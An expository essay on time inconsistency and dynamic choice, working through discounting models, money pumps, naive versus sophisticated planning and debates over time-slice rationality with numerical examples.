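# Coordinating with one's future self: stable preferences, commitments, promises and precommitment

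## One agent at different times: preferences, plans and discounting

Coordinating with one's future self is a problem for any agent whose plans take time to carry out. A person who decides to save for old age or to give up smoking must do most of the work later, when she may want something else. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and philosophers treat it as part of the theory of dynamic choice, which deals with choices spread out over time. The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, believed that he was the first to analyse it. He imagined a person who picks the best plan for using up a fixed stock of goods, and argued that she would generally not keep to it if she were free to reconsider, even if everything had turned out as she expected.

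The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who wants a decent pension and means to pay into it regularly. Each time a contribution falls due, she would rather spend the money on one more small treat and cut back afterwards. She has learnt nothing new about pensions or treats, and if asked about next year's contributions, she would sincerely say she wants to pay them. She may still reach retirement with very little saved.

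Theorists describe such a case by treating the worker as a series of selves at different times. A *temporal self* is the agent at one time, with the preferences and beliefs it has then. A *plan* is a choice made now about what to do at several later times. The worker's January self can make a plan, but her February and March selves have to carry it out. A *preference reversal* is a switch in her ranking of two options as time passes, without new information about them. An agent has *dynamic consistency* if its later selves still prefer the plan made earlier, provided they have no new information.

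Strotz compared a person's successive selves to brothers who live off a family estate. Each year the oldest brother decides how to share out the proceeds, then dies, and the next oldest takes over with his own view of how much each brother should count. The first brother's plan can fail even if none of them is foolish. The comparison assumes only that a person's preferences can differ from one date to another, not that a person is literally a crowd.

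### Three ways to discount the future

To discount a reward is to give it less weight because it lies in the future. Paul Samuelson proposed the standard method, *exponential discounting*, in 1937. In his model, an agent values a stream of consumption by multiplying the utility of each period by a weight and adding up the results. The weight for a period t steps away is δᵗ, where δ = 1/(1+ρ) and ρ is the discount rate. If each period is a day and δ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining value for every day of delay, whether that day is tomorrow or a day next year. Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) attributes the model's success largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula.

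*Hyperbolic discounting* reduces value steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. Its simplest form gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1+t), so the weights run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A reward loses half its value over the first day of delay. Over the second day it loses a third of what remains, and over the thirty-first only about 3 per cent.

Economists also use a *present-bias* form, which is easier to handle. A reward available now has weight 1, and a reward at any later time t has weight β·δᵗ, where β is below 1. The extra impatience applies only between now and later, because the relative weights of any two future dates are the same as under exponential discounting.

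*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an example in which an agent knows on Monday that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 immediately and 30 on Wednesday. The agent weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t). On Monday, the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent wants its Tuesday self to wait. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth its full 16 and the 30 is worth only 30/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16. The table compares this with the same choice under the other two forms, using values of δ and β picked for illustration.

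| Discounting | Monday's value of 16 on Tuesday | Monday's value of 30 on Wednesday | Tuesday's value of 16 | Tuesday's value of 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1+t) | 8 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Present-bias, β = 0.5, δ = 1 | 8 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.6 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 16 | 18 |

The exponential agent waits on both days. A more impatient one with δ = 0.5 would prefer the 16 on both days, valuing the two rewards at 8 and 7.5 on Monday and at 16 and 15 on Tuesday. Impatience alone therefore produces no conflict between selves. A hyperbolic discounter reverses only on some choices. If the earlier reward is 16, Monday's self wants to wait for any later reward above 24, while Tuesday's self wants to wait only for one above 32, so they disagree only about amounts between 24 and 32.

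Frederick and colleagues call hyperbolic discounting the best documented departure from Samuelson's model. In one study they review, Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need to receive in a month, a year or ten years to make up for not getting $15 immediately. The median answers of $20, $50 and $100 correspond to yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. Other experimenters directly observed preferences reversing as rewards got closer, in pigeons as well as in people. For example, someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow.

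When Frederick and colleagues excluded studies with horizons of a year or less, they found no sign that discount rates keep falling, which fits the present-bias form better than a smooth hyperbola. Daniel Read found that people discount more in total when an interval is divided into parts, which could produce Thaler's pattern without any decline in the rate. The experimenters who reported reversals asked subjects both questions on the same day, so they did not observe anyone abandoning an earlier choice.

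### Strotz's result

Strotz worked out how an agent must discount the future if it is to keep to its plans. In his model, an agent at time τ values a consumption path C by summing λ(t−τ)·u[C(t), t] over all dates t, where u is the utility of consumption at date t and λ is a discount weight that depends only on the delay between τ and t. The agent has a fixed stock to divide over its life, faces no uncertainty, and may revise its plan at any moment. Under these conditions, its later selves will confirm the original plan if and only if discounting is exponential, meaning that λ falls at a constant proportional rate, so that λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k.

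In 1956 an agent decides how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. The division depends on the weight it gives to consumption two years away relative to consumption one year away. In 1957 it can divide the same stock again, and the division now depends on the weight of consumption one year away relative to immediate consumption. It will choose the same division only if the two ratios are equal. For the agent to keep to its plans over every pair of neighbouring years, each additional year of delay must multiply the weight by the same number, so the weights must be exponential.

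The condition about delay matters because an agent whose weights are tied to calendar dates can keep to its plan even if those weights are not exponential. Strotz observed that he might care especially about drinking champagne next 26 September because the date is close, or because it is his birthday. Of these two reasons, only the closeness changes as the day approaches. Suppose that the agent in the 16-or-30 example permanently tied its Monday weights to the days themselves, with 1/2 for Tuesday and 1/3 for Wednesday. On Tuesday it would still count the 16 as 8 and the 30 as 10, so it would wait. In the original example, the agent reverses its preference because its weights depend on how far away each day is, and so change as time passes.

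Exponential discounting does not guarantee consistency either, if δ changes over time. An agent with δ = 0.6 on Monday plans to wait for the 30, but if its δ is 0.5 on Tuesday, it takes the 16. The economist Yoram Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguished these cases using two further properties. Preferences are stationary if, on any one day, adding the same delay to two payments never changes which the agent prefers. They are time invariant if the agent makes the same choice between a payment now and another in a week, whenever the choice is offered. Halevy proved that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency (his name for dynamic consistency) imply the third. An experimenter who sees a reversal on a single day can therefore infer inconsistency over time only by assuming time invariance.

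Halevy tested the assumption on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $100 immediately and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later, then faced the same choice with both payments delayed by four weeks. Four weeks later they faced the second choice again, with the $100 now payable immediately. Of the 117 students in his main analysis, 56 demanded the same compensation for the week's wait as they had four weeks earlier. Of the 61 who did not, 25 had demanded the same compensation in both choices on the first day, so their patience had changed in the meantime. Only 3 of the 117 fit the textbook description of a stable bias towards the present.

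The sums were small and the delays short, and money is not consumption, since a student can save a payment and spend it whenever she likes. Halevy also suspected that some of the students who took every immediate payment were short of cash. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found inconsistency when people decided about effort but not when they decided about money, a difference that Halevy attributes to the design of their experiment. Reversals of the 16-or-30 kind do occur and are worth analysing, but Halevy's results are evidence against treating present bias as the usual reason people go back on a choice.

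An agent whose preferences reverse over time may not be irrational. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that at each time the agent can have a complete and transitive ranking of its options and pick the best one, which is all that economists usually ask of a rational agent. They go on to argue that artificial agents might have such preferences. Strotz saw nothing plainly irrational in the conflict between an agent's present and later preferences, but he thought it was a mistake not to take that conflict into account.

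### Four reasons for abandoning a plan

The least troubling reason for dropping a plan is new information. If the worker stops her pension payments because she has learnt that the fund is insolvent, her earlier self would have wanted her to stop. The psychiatrist George Ainslie notes that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, allows no other reason, because it treats a person's motives as constant until she learns something. He argues that hyperbolic discounting would instead give people a basic mistrust of their future selves.

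As Strotz put it, a reversal caused by discounting occurs because the agent's old discount function has shifted forward in time, without any unexpected change in its tastes or knowledge. One can recognise such a reversal by its pattern. The agent that takes the 16 this Tuesday will again prefer to wait if someone offers it the same choice for next week.

Some preferences only appear to reverse over time. Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, describes a person who likes an occasional glass of wine but not one every day. She wants wine today but not in ten days, because she knows she will have had some on day nine. Her preference seems to change with distance, but she and her later self agree that she should not have wine on day ten. Before concluding that a person's present and later preferences conflict, one has to check what else she expects to get around each date.

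A lasting change of taste or values differs from a discounting reversal, in which the old preference returns once the temptation recedes. A student may train as a lawyer to pay for a life of travel and find at forty that she wants to stay at home. If she foresaw the change and planned for it, her earlier and later selves need not conflict, and Strotz's model allows for this by letting u vary with the date. If her younger self would have rejected the new values, the plan fails however she discounts. The philosopher Derek Parfit connected changes in values to discounting. He argued that a later self who shares few of my present hopes and ideals is less fully me, so it cannot be irrational for me to care less about that self. This is a claim about what is rational, so it does not depend on how people actually behave. Shane Frederick looked for such a link in practice and found no relation between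 people's discount rates and how similar they felt to themselves five years earlier or later.

Finally, an agent may abandon a plan because it cannot rank the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kay, who finds neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course better than the other. The two are not equally good either, since adding a seventh day to the holiday would not make it better than the course. John Broome found the same structure in the story of Abraham, whom God commands to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac cannot be ranked. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain and, at its foot, reasonably turn back. Turning back there is worse than never having left, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. Abraham ends up with this worse outcome even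 though his preferences have not reversed and he has learnt nothing new.

Only a change prompted by new information is plainly compatible with dynamic consistency. Preference reversals caused by discounting violate it, and so do changes of value unless the earlier self had allowed for them. Abraham's case falls between the definitions because his later self prefers neither turning back nor continuing with the plan.

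### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Agents with the same preferences can differ in how they deal with their later selves. A *naive* agent plans as if its later selves will share its present preferences, so on Monday it expects to take the 30, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. A *sophisticated* agent correctly predicts its later selves' choices and plans around them, as Strotz advised. A *resolute* agent carries out an earlier plan because it adopted that plan, even when it would now choose otherwise. On Tuesday it passes up the 16, even though it then values the 16 above the 30.

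In *Who Are I*, a survey of the mathematics of such conflicts, He and Zhou (2021) doubt that we can say whether naive or sophisticated agents do better, because there is no common standard for comparing them. The same problem arises for the agent that waits. Waiting is better by Monday's weights (10 against 8) but worse by Tuesday's (15 against 16), and the discount function does not settle which day's weights should count.

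## Why an agent gains from later preferences it can rely on

Even if nothing settles whether Monday's or Tuesday's weights should count, Monday's self has practical reasons to want a Tuesday self it can rely on. For example, it may be starting something that only a later self can finish, or dealing with people who need to know what it will do. Preferences that change in ways the agent can foresee might serve it just as well as preferences that never change, so one has to ask which of the two each argument supports.

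### Projects that a later self has to finish

Suppose that an agent can pay 10 now to begin a project, and that its later self can then pay 10 more to complete it and receive 30. The argument for wanting a reliable later self has three premises:

1. The first payment is worth nothing unless someone makes the second.
2. Only the later self can make the second payment.
3. The agent has to decide whether to start before it knows what the later self will do.

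Suppose an agent that starts a project gains 10 if its later self finishes and loses 10 if it quits. If p is the chance that it finishes, starting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. This is above zero only if p exceeds one half. An agent that is certain to finish gains 10 from the project, while an agent with p = 0.4 should turn it down.

The threshold depends on how much of the cost comes early. If the agent must pay 15 at the start and 5 at the end, p has to exceed 0.6, but if it pays 5 at the start and 15 at the end, p only has to exceed one third. Long projects are harder to justify because every later self has to continue. If ten later selves each have a 93 per cent chance of carrying on, the chance of finishing is only 48 per cent.

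In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* (2019), the philosopher Ryan Doody gives an example of an agent who has to bet on her own later preferences. A game show contestant sees two boxes, box A containing a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. She puts a $50 voucher in one of the boxes and then immediately chooses which box to take home. She slightly prefers the beach, but she might change her mind before she chooses. Putting the voucher in box B makes sense only if the chance that she will change her mind is at most one half, because otherwise she is more likely to leave the voucher behind than to take it home.

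In the staged project, the later self does not have to share all of the earlier self's preferences. The first 10 is a *sunk cost*, a cost that no later choice can recover, so the later self will finish if it values the reward at more than the second 10. The value it places on the reward can fall from 30 to 11 and it will still finish. The earlier self would not want it to finish in every case, either. If the reward turns out to be worth only 5, both selves would want to save the second payment.

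An agent with unreliable preferences can still get part of the benefit by predicting what it will later prefer. Suppose three agents are each offered many such projects. The first finishes half of those it starts but cannot tell in advance which half, so it gains nothing on average by starting. The second would also finish half, but it knows which ones and starts only those, gaining an average of 5 per project offered. The third finishes every project and gains 10 on each. Prediction therefore accounts for half of the third agent's advantage over the first, and the other half depends on later selves who complete the projects the second agent would abandon. This argument supports preferences stable enough for the agent to finish a worthwhile project, which takes more than predictability but does not require preferences that never change.

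### Trading with an agent whose preferences reverse

Suppose the agent in the 16-or-30 example already has a claim to the 16 on Tuesday. On Monday, a dealer offers to exchange it for a claim to the 30 on Wednesday, for a fee of 0.5. The agent values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it pays. On Tuesday it values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15, so it pays another 0.5 to swap back. It now has the claim it started with and has lost 1 in fees. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*. If the agent's preferences reverse in the same way each week, the dealer can repeat the trades each time.

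The argument against reversing preferences assumes that the agent prefers the 30 on Monday and the 16 on Tuesday, and that on each day it accepts any trade that gives it something it prefers, after allowing for the fee. It therefore pays to swap the 16 for the 30 on Monday, then pays again to swap back on Tuesday. Both selves would rather have the 16 without fees than with them, so both consider this result worse than making no trades. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.6 would also pay the first fee, but it would then keep the 30.

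A sophisticated agent does not satisfy the second premise. On Monday it predicts that its Tuesday self will swap back, so accepting the dealer's offer would leave it with the 16 it already has, minus fees of 0.5 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday. By Monday's weights this is worth 8 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 7.25, compared with 8 for keeping the original claim. The agent refuses and loses no money, but it misses the 30 it wanted on Monday. A resolute agent would pay Monday's fee to get the 30 and then refuse to swap back. The table shows how Monday's and Tuesday's selves would value each result, with Tuesday's self counting Monday's fee at its full 0.5.

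| Agent | Trades | Result | Value by Monday's weights | Value by Tuesday's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Swaps on both days | 16, less two fees | 7.25 | 15 |
| Sophisticated | Makes no swap | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Resolute | Swaps on Monday only | 30, less one fee | 9.5 | 14.5 |

Both selves rank the sophisticated agent above the naive one, but the resolute agent does best by Monday's weights and worst by Tuesday's. The money pump therefore gives the agent a reason to predict its own reversals, but no reason to wait for the 30 that both selves would accept.

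Whether this counts as an argument for dynamic consistency depends on the definition. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson call an agent dynamically consistent if it carries out its initial plan at each choice. The sophisticated agent meets this standard because it planned to keep the 16 and did so, but it fails a standard that requires its preferences to agree over time, because Monday's self would have preferred a plan that Tuesday's self rejects. Bradley and Stefánsson say that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophistication, so most would accept an agent whose preferences reverse as long as it plans for the reversals.

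Foresight does not protect an agent from every money pump. Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes introduced the money-pump argument in 1955 to criticise intransitive preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex has such preferences over three types of computer. He pays a dollar for each of three trades and ends up with the type he started with and $97 of his original $100. He could avoid this by looking ahead, but Wlodek Rabinowicz and Tom Dougherty later devised versions that also work against agents who correctly anticipate the offers.

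The dealer can do the same to a sophisticated agent whose preferences reverse. Suppose it has one claim to the 16 and another to the 30. On Monday the dealer offers a final exchange of the 16 for a second 30, for a fee of 0.5. On Tuesday he offers to exchange one 30 for a 16, also for 0.5, whatever the agent did on Monday. Tuesday's self gains 0.5 by accepting, since 16 − 15 − 0.5 = 0.5. Monday's self knows this but cannot prevent it, and gains 1.5 from its own trade whatever Tuesday's self does. Both selves therefore trade, and the agent ends up with one 16 and one 30, as before, but has paid 1 in fees.

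Both selves would have preferred no trades. By Monday's weights, the two claims were worth 18 without fees and 17.25 with them. The agent lost even though it foresaw everything, because each self did better by trading regardless of what the other did. Unchanging preferences would have prevented this, but so would an arrangement that let Monday's self stop Tuesday's from trading. When each self can lose through the other's choices, prediction is not enough, and the argument supports either stable preferences or some means of binding the selves.

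An agent whose tastes change for good is much less exposed to exploitation. Someone who stops liking the beach may pay once to exchange her holiday, but a dealer cannot sell the beach back to her unless her old preference returns. The money pump is mainly an argument against preferences that keep going back and forth, and it applies only when someone is in a position to profit from them.

### Other people's reliance on the agent

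Most agents need help from other people, some of whom have to act first. Suppose that a partner pays the first 10 towards the project described above, the agent's later self pays the second 10, and they divide the 30 equally. The partner gains 5 if the agent follows through and loses 10 if it does not, so she should join only if she thinks the agent is more than two-thirds likely to follow through. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of finishing has reason to start the project alone, but it will not find a well-informed partner on these terms.

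An agent gains from acting in ways that others can predict, because other people will commit their own time or money only if they expect it to do its part. They cannot see into its mind, so they have to judge mostly by what it has done before. If its choices seem to change for no reason, they can learn little from its record about what it will do next, and they will look for someone else.

Doody adds that being wrong about oneself is especially damaging. A person has better evidence about her own plans and feelings than anyone else does, so if she cannot predict what she will want, others will doubt that they can predict it. Because that evidence is private, they also cannot check whether her mistake was reasonable or careless.

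This argument does not require unchanging preferences. As Doody notes, people can coordinate with someone whose preferences change predictably, as they do when she grows up or goes through a major life change. A partner who knows that the agent becomes impatient on Tuesdays can ask for payment on Monday. But predictability alone is not enough to attract partners, since a person who always breaks her agreements is easy to predict. Others must be able to predict that she will act in a way that suits them, whatever she wants at the time.

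Predictability also makes an agent easier to exploit. The dealer in the money pump profits because he knows when the agent's preferences will reverse, and he would risk a loss by trading with an agent whose preferences he could not predict. An agent has reason to be predictable to the people it works with, but not to anyone trying to exploit it.

### Costly choices by agents whose preferences stay the same

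Even an agent with stable preferences can make a series of choices that leaves it worse off than it needed to be. Broome's Abraham sets out to sacrifice Isaac and then turns back, which is worse than never having left. His preferences do not change, so he could not have avoided this by predicting a change in them. He could even know them perfectly and still not know whether he will continue or turn back at the mountain, because they permit both.

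Broome (2001) argues in *Are intentions reasons?* that setting out does not give Abraham a new reason to continue. If intending to do something created a reason to do it, people could justify an otherwise unjustified act simply by deciding to do it. Abraham could give himself a reason to kill his son by resolving to do so. Broome thinks that intentions matter because rationality requires a person's attitudes to be consistent. For example, someone who intends an end should also intend the means to it. This requirement applies to how Abraham's intentions fit together, but meeting it doesn't show that what he intends is justified.

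How one judges Abraham also depends on why he cannot rank his options. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, distinguishes soft incommensurateness, which is simply vagueness, from hard incommensurateness, which is not. If Abraham's case is vague, his comparison can be made precise in several acceptable ways. On some of them, obeying God is better than turning back, so turning back was a mistake. On the others, obeying God is no better than turning back and therefore worse than never having left, so setting out was a mistake. He definitely made one of these mistakes, even though nothing determines which. If the incommensurateness is hard, he may have made neither.

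In Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, also discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent's preferences are stable and fully known. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he may go up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower one. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next setting and the money. If he keeps accepting, he ends up with $10 million but in so much pain that he would give up all the money to be back at 0. His preferences are intransitive, and keeping them fixed only makes it more certain that he will reach the top setting.

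The cases of Abraham and the self-torturer show that stable preferences are not enough. Each would do better by treating several choices as one. The self-torturer could decide at the start which setting to stop at, and Abraham could decide not to reopen the question after leaving home unless he learns something new. Such policies help only if a later self follows them even when its preferences do not require it to. In Michael Bratman's theory of planning, intentions steady later choices in this way.

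### The view that rationality concerns one moment at a time

These arguments show why an earlier self would want reliable successors, but they do not show that a later self does anything wrong when it acts on its own preferences. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that it does not. He holds that when we evaluate someone's rationality, we should treat the relation between two of her time-slices (his term for her selves at different times) much like the relation between two different people. If he is right, Tuesday's self is no more obliged to want what Monday's self wanted than to want what her neighbour wants.

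Hedden gives two motivations for this view. The first is that it would be odd if we had to solve puzzles about personal identity, such as imagined cases in which one person divides into two, before we could say what it is rational for someone to believe or do. The second is a moderate form of *internalism*, the view that what is rational for a person depends on her own perspective. Doody illustrates this with a person who has forgotten yesterday's plans and so cannot use the advice to follow them. She could use the advice to follow whatever plans she now believes she made, but that advice concerns only her present state of mind.

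Hedden applies the view to a version of Derek Parfit's story about a Russian nobleman. At 20 the nobleman is left-wing, and he knows that by middle age he will be just as firmly right-wing. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. Each self prefers to donate whether or not the other does, but both would rather keep the money than have the two donations cancel out. If both donate, the outcome is worse in both selves' view than if neither had, as in the money pump with two claims.

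Hedden compares the two selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. We do not usually call the players irrational as a pair. In his view, a person's options at any time are the decisions she can make at that time, so no single self chooses the whole sequence of donations. The young nobleman makes a mistake if he believes he can bind his older self and fails to do so. If he does not believe he can, both donations can be rational.

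On this view, the earlier arguments all remain good advice for Monday's self, who should still estimate the chance of follow-through, refuse the dealer's first offer and look for ways to restrict what Tuesday's self can do. But the view denies that Tuesday's self must cooperate merely because Monday's self planned on it. DiGiovanni defends the same position in *Against dynamic consistency* and warns against mistaking intentions for commitments. An intention does not secure the benefits of commitment if the agent could still decide otherwise when the time comes.

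One reply is that reasoning takes time. Someone who works through a long proof relies on steps she completed earlier, and we criticise her if she changes her assumptions halfway through. Her mistake is hard to describe by looking at a single instant. Hedden has allowed that there may be rational requirements on such processes, but only if they follow from more basic requirements on how a person should be at each moment. This narrows the disagreement, since both sides could then criticise the same reasoner and would differ only about the ultimate source of her error.

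One can also question the comparison with two prisoners. Prisoners have separate lives, and neither has to live with what happens to the other. The self that takes the 16 on Tuesday will still be there on Wednesday, when the 30 would have arrived. Wednesday's self also inherits the memories, debts and most of the projects of Tuesday's self. These connections give the two selves reasons to cooperate that strangers lack, although a defender of the time-slice view can accept them as reasons that Tuesday's self has on Tuesday. The nobleman's case is harder for Hedden's critics, because his older self no longer cares about the causes his younger self wanted to support.

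### Doody's account of why norms over time seem to exist

Some sequences of choices seem foolish, which is puzzling if rationality concerns only one moment at a time, as the time-slice view holds. In Doody's example, someone pays a nickel to trade her banana for an apple, then another nickel to trade back. Doody tries to explain why, if the time-slice view is true, people still feel that there are *diachronic* norms, meaning norms about how a person's choices should fit together over time. He does not argue that the view is true.

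He starts with the game show contestant. Suppose she puts the $50 voucher in the box with the beach holiday, then changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday. She could have had the skiing holiday and the $50. Her conduct seems irrational, even though she made a reasonable prediction and then chose what she wanted.

In a second show, the boxes contain a cruise and a holiday on a ranch. Everyone knows the ranch holiday has a five in six chance of being in box B. The contestant prefers the ranch, so she puts the voucher in box B. The host then reveals that the ranch holiday is in box A, and she takes that box without the voucher. Here too, she has given up $50 that she could have had with the same holiday, but this time she just seems unlucky.

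Doody thinks that we judge the two contestants differently because only the first could have hidden her mistake. Nobody else knows that her preference has changed, so if she had taken the beach holiday and the voucher, everyone would have assumed that she got what she wanted. In the second contestant's case, the audience knows where the prizes are and can infer from the voucher which one she hoped for.

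He suggests that people want to be able to tell a flattering and plausible story about their lives. We depend on cooperation and prefer partners who are predictable and judge risks well, so we benefit from looking like such a person. Over time people came to want this for its own sake, much as they enjoy sweet food even when it contains no useful calories. The first contestant has this desire when she chooses a box. If it is stronger than her slight preference for skiing, taking the skiing holiday goes against her own present desires. Her choice is then an ordinary mistake at one time, even though it looks like a violation of a norm over time.

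The account must also explain why we forgive some changes of mind. Doody discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his sick mother. In Doody's version, the student joins the army, completes his training and then goes home. Like Abraham, he would have done better never to have left, but few people would call him irrational. Doody points out that much more is at stake than a consistent life story, and that it would be selfish to choose on that basis. Months have also passed since the first decision, and the choice may change what kind of person the student is, so he has less reason to act in keeping with his old self's story.

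The philosopher Sarah Moss, whom Doody quotes, treats our willingness to forgive as evidence for the time-slice view. She thinks that changing one's mind is not wrong in itself, and that we object to changes that are quick, unreflective, repeated or strategic because they may not be genuine. Doody is not persuaded that this favours her side, because someone who believes in norms over time can say that the student violated one but does not deserve blame.

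Doody's account is harder to defend for an agent that doesn't care about its reputation. Suppose an asocial alien puts the voucher in one box and takes the other. It doesn't want a flattering story, so by Doody's explanation it need not have made a mistake, but it still seems irrational. Doody replies that we should not trust this reaction. Calling people irrational is partly a way of pressing them to behave predictably, and we may react to the alien as if it were a member of our own community.

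This reply gives a reason to doubt the reaction but does not show that it is wrong. A critic could say that the alien, like the first contestant, should have known its own preferences, whereas nobody could have known how a die would land. Doody answers that people may have no control over their later preferences, and that on the time-slice view a person's future preferences are as external to her as the contents of a box. The second part of his answer will not persuade anyone who rejects that view. Doody acknowledges that his evolutionary explanation is speculative, but he cites psychological research suggesting that people try to appear consistent even in private.

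Doody's explanation depends on the claim that people prefer partners whose behaviour they can predict. If he is right, the contestant has a reason to care whether others can count on her, but no duty to honour her earlier choice.

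## Predicting what later selves will do

When a plan runs over several days, today's self can predict tomorrow's choice only by working out what tomorrow's self will expect the next day's self to do. Suppose an agent can pay 4 today to start a project and 16 tomorrow to finish it, and the finished project pays 30 the day after that. The agent has a present bias with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so it counts all later payoffs at half their value. Today it values the project at −4 + ½(30 − 16) = 3 and wants it done. Tomorrow the rest of the project will be worth −16 + ½(30) = −1, so tomorrow's self will quit. A naive agent starts the project and loses the 4, while a sophisticated agent foresees that it would quit and never starts.

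Strotz advised a person who cannot bind his later selves to look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". He called this consistent planning. In the example, the agent would follow through on only two plans: doing nothing, or paying 4 and then quitting. Doing nothing is the better of the two. Finishing the project is better still by today's weights, but tomorrow's self would not finish it.

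Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing whatever is close, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan consistently. On this view, splurges and binges are lapses in which people briefly return to their original discount function. He also proposed a formula for the consistent plan, but economists later found his analysis flawed. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari were among those who reworked it, in 1973, by treating the self at each date as a separate player in a game.

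### The game between selves

Each self in this game controls only the choice at its own date but also cares about what happens at other dates. One can solve the game by *backward induction*, starting with the last self. That self has no successors, so it picks what it likes best. The self before it takes that choice as given and picks its own best action, and so on back to the present. If there is a last date and no self is ever indifferent between its options, this method gives exactly one answer.

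An *intrapersonal equilibrium* is a set of choices in which each temporal self does best by its own preferences, given what the others do. In He and Zhou's formal definition, a strategy specifies an action for every date and every situation the agent might be in at that date. It is an equilibrium if no self, in any situation, could do better by changing its own action while later selves keep to the strategy. The definition covers situations the agent never expects to reach, which matters for threats between selves.

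In continuous time the definition has to be modified, because changing an action at a single instant has no effect. Theorists therefore let each self control a short interval and ask whether it would gain by deviating as the interval shrinks towards zero. The same method works for conflicts unrelated to discounting. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, apply it to agents whose goals depend on their circumstances, such as an investor whose aversion to risk changes with her wealth.

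### A task that becomes more costly and a reward that grows

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin describe someone who goes to the cinema every Saturday. Over the next four weeks, the cinema is showing a mediocre film (worth 3 to her), a good one (5), a great one (8) and one with Johnny Depp (13). She also has to write a report for work within those four weeks, which means missing one of the films. The report's benefit comes later and is the same whichever week she writes it, so she only has to compare the films.

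An agent with consistent preferences writes the report in week 1 and misses the mediocre film. The table shows how two agents with β = 0.5 reason. Each compares the full value of the film it would miss by writing now with half the value of the film it expects to miss if it waits.

| Week | Cost of acting now | Naive agent's weighted cost of waiting | Sophisticated agent's weighted cost of waiting |
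|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (expects to act in week 2) | 2.5 (expects to act in week 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (expects to act in week 3) | 6.5 (expects to act in week 4) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (expects to act in week 4) | 6.5 (expects to act in week 4) |
| 4 | 13 | has to act | has to act |

The naive agent waits in week 1 because it expects to write the report in week 2. In week 2 it makes the same mistake about week 3, and in week 3 it puts the report off again, so it misses the Johnny Depp film.

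The sophisticated agent works backwards. Its week-3 self would wait, because it counts giving up 13 in week 4 as only 6.5, which is less than the 8 it would give up by writing the report immediately. Its week-2 self predicts this and also counts the week-4 loss as 6.5, so it writes the report and gives up 5. The week-1 self foresees this and can safely watch the mediocre film. The agent writes the report a week later than it should, but it avoids delaying until week 4.

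Now suppose she has no report to write but has a coupon for one of the four films and no money for the others. A consistent agent waits for the Johnny Depp film in week 4. The other two agents compare the full value of this week's film with half the value of the film they expect to see if they wait.

| Week | Reward for acting now | Naive agent's weighted value of waiting | Sophisticated agent's weighted value of waiting |
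|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (expects to act in week 4) | 2.5 (expects to act in week 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (expects to act in week 4) | 4 (expects to act in week 3) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (expects to act in week 4) | 6.5 (expects to act in week 4) |
| 4 | 13 | has to act | has to act |

The naive agent holds out for the Johnny Depp film until week 3, when it gives in and sees the great film. The sophisticated agent knows that in week 3 it would give in, so in week 2 it would be choosing between 5 now and a later 8 that it counts as 4, and it would take the 5. In week 1 it is therefore choosing between 3 now and a later 5 that it counts as 2.5, so it uses the coupon on the mediocre film.

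In week 1, the sophisticated agent values both the great film (4) and the Johnny Depp film (6.5) more than the mediocre one (3), and would commit itself to either if it could. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare its reasoning to a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. The players expect to betray each other in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the first.

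### Why foresight helps with costs and can hurt with rewards

In both examples the sophisticated agent acts before the naive one because the naive agent overrates what it will get by waiting. The naive agent expects its later selves to choose as it would like them to, while the sophisticated agent correctly expects less. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when an agent has to do something exactly once, a sophisticated agent never does it later than a naive agent with the same preferences.

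Foresight pushes the agent to act sooner in both cases. This counteracts the temptation to delay the report, but it makes the agent use the coupon even earlier when it is already tempted to use it too soon.

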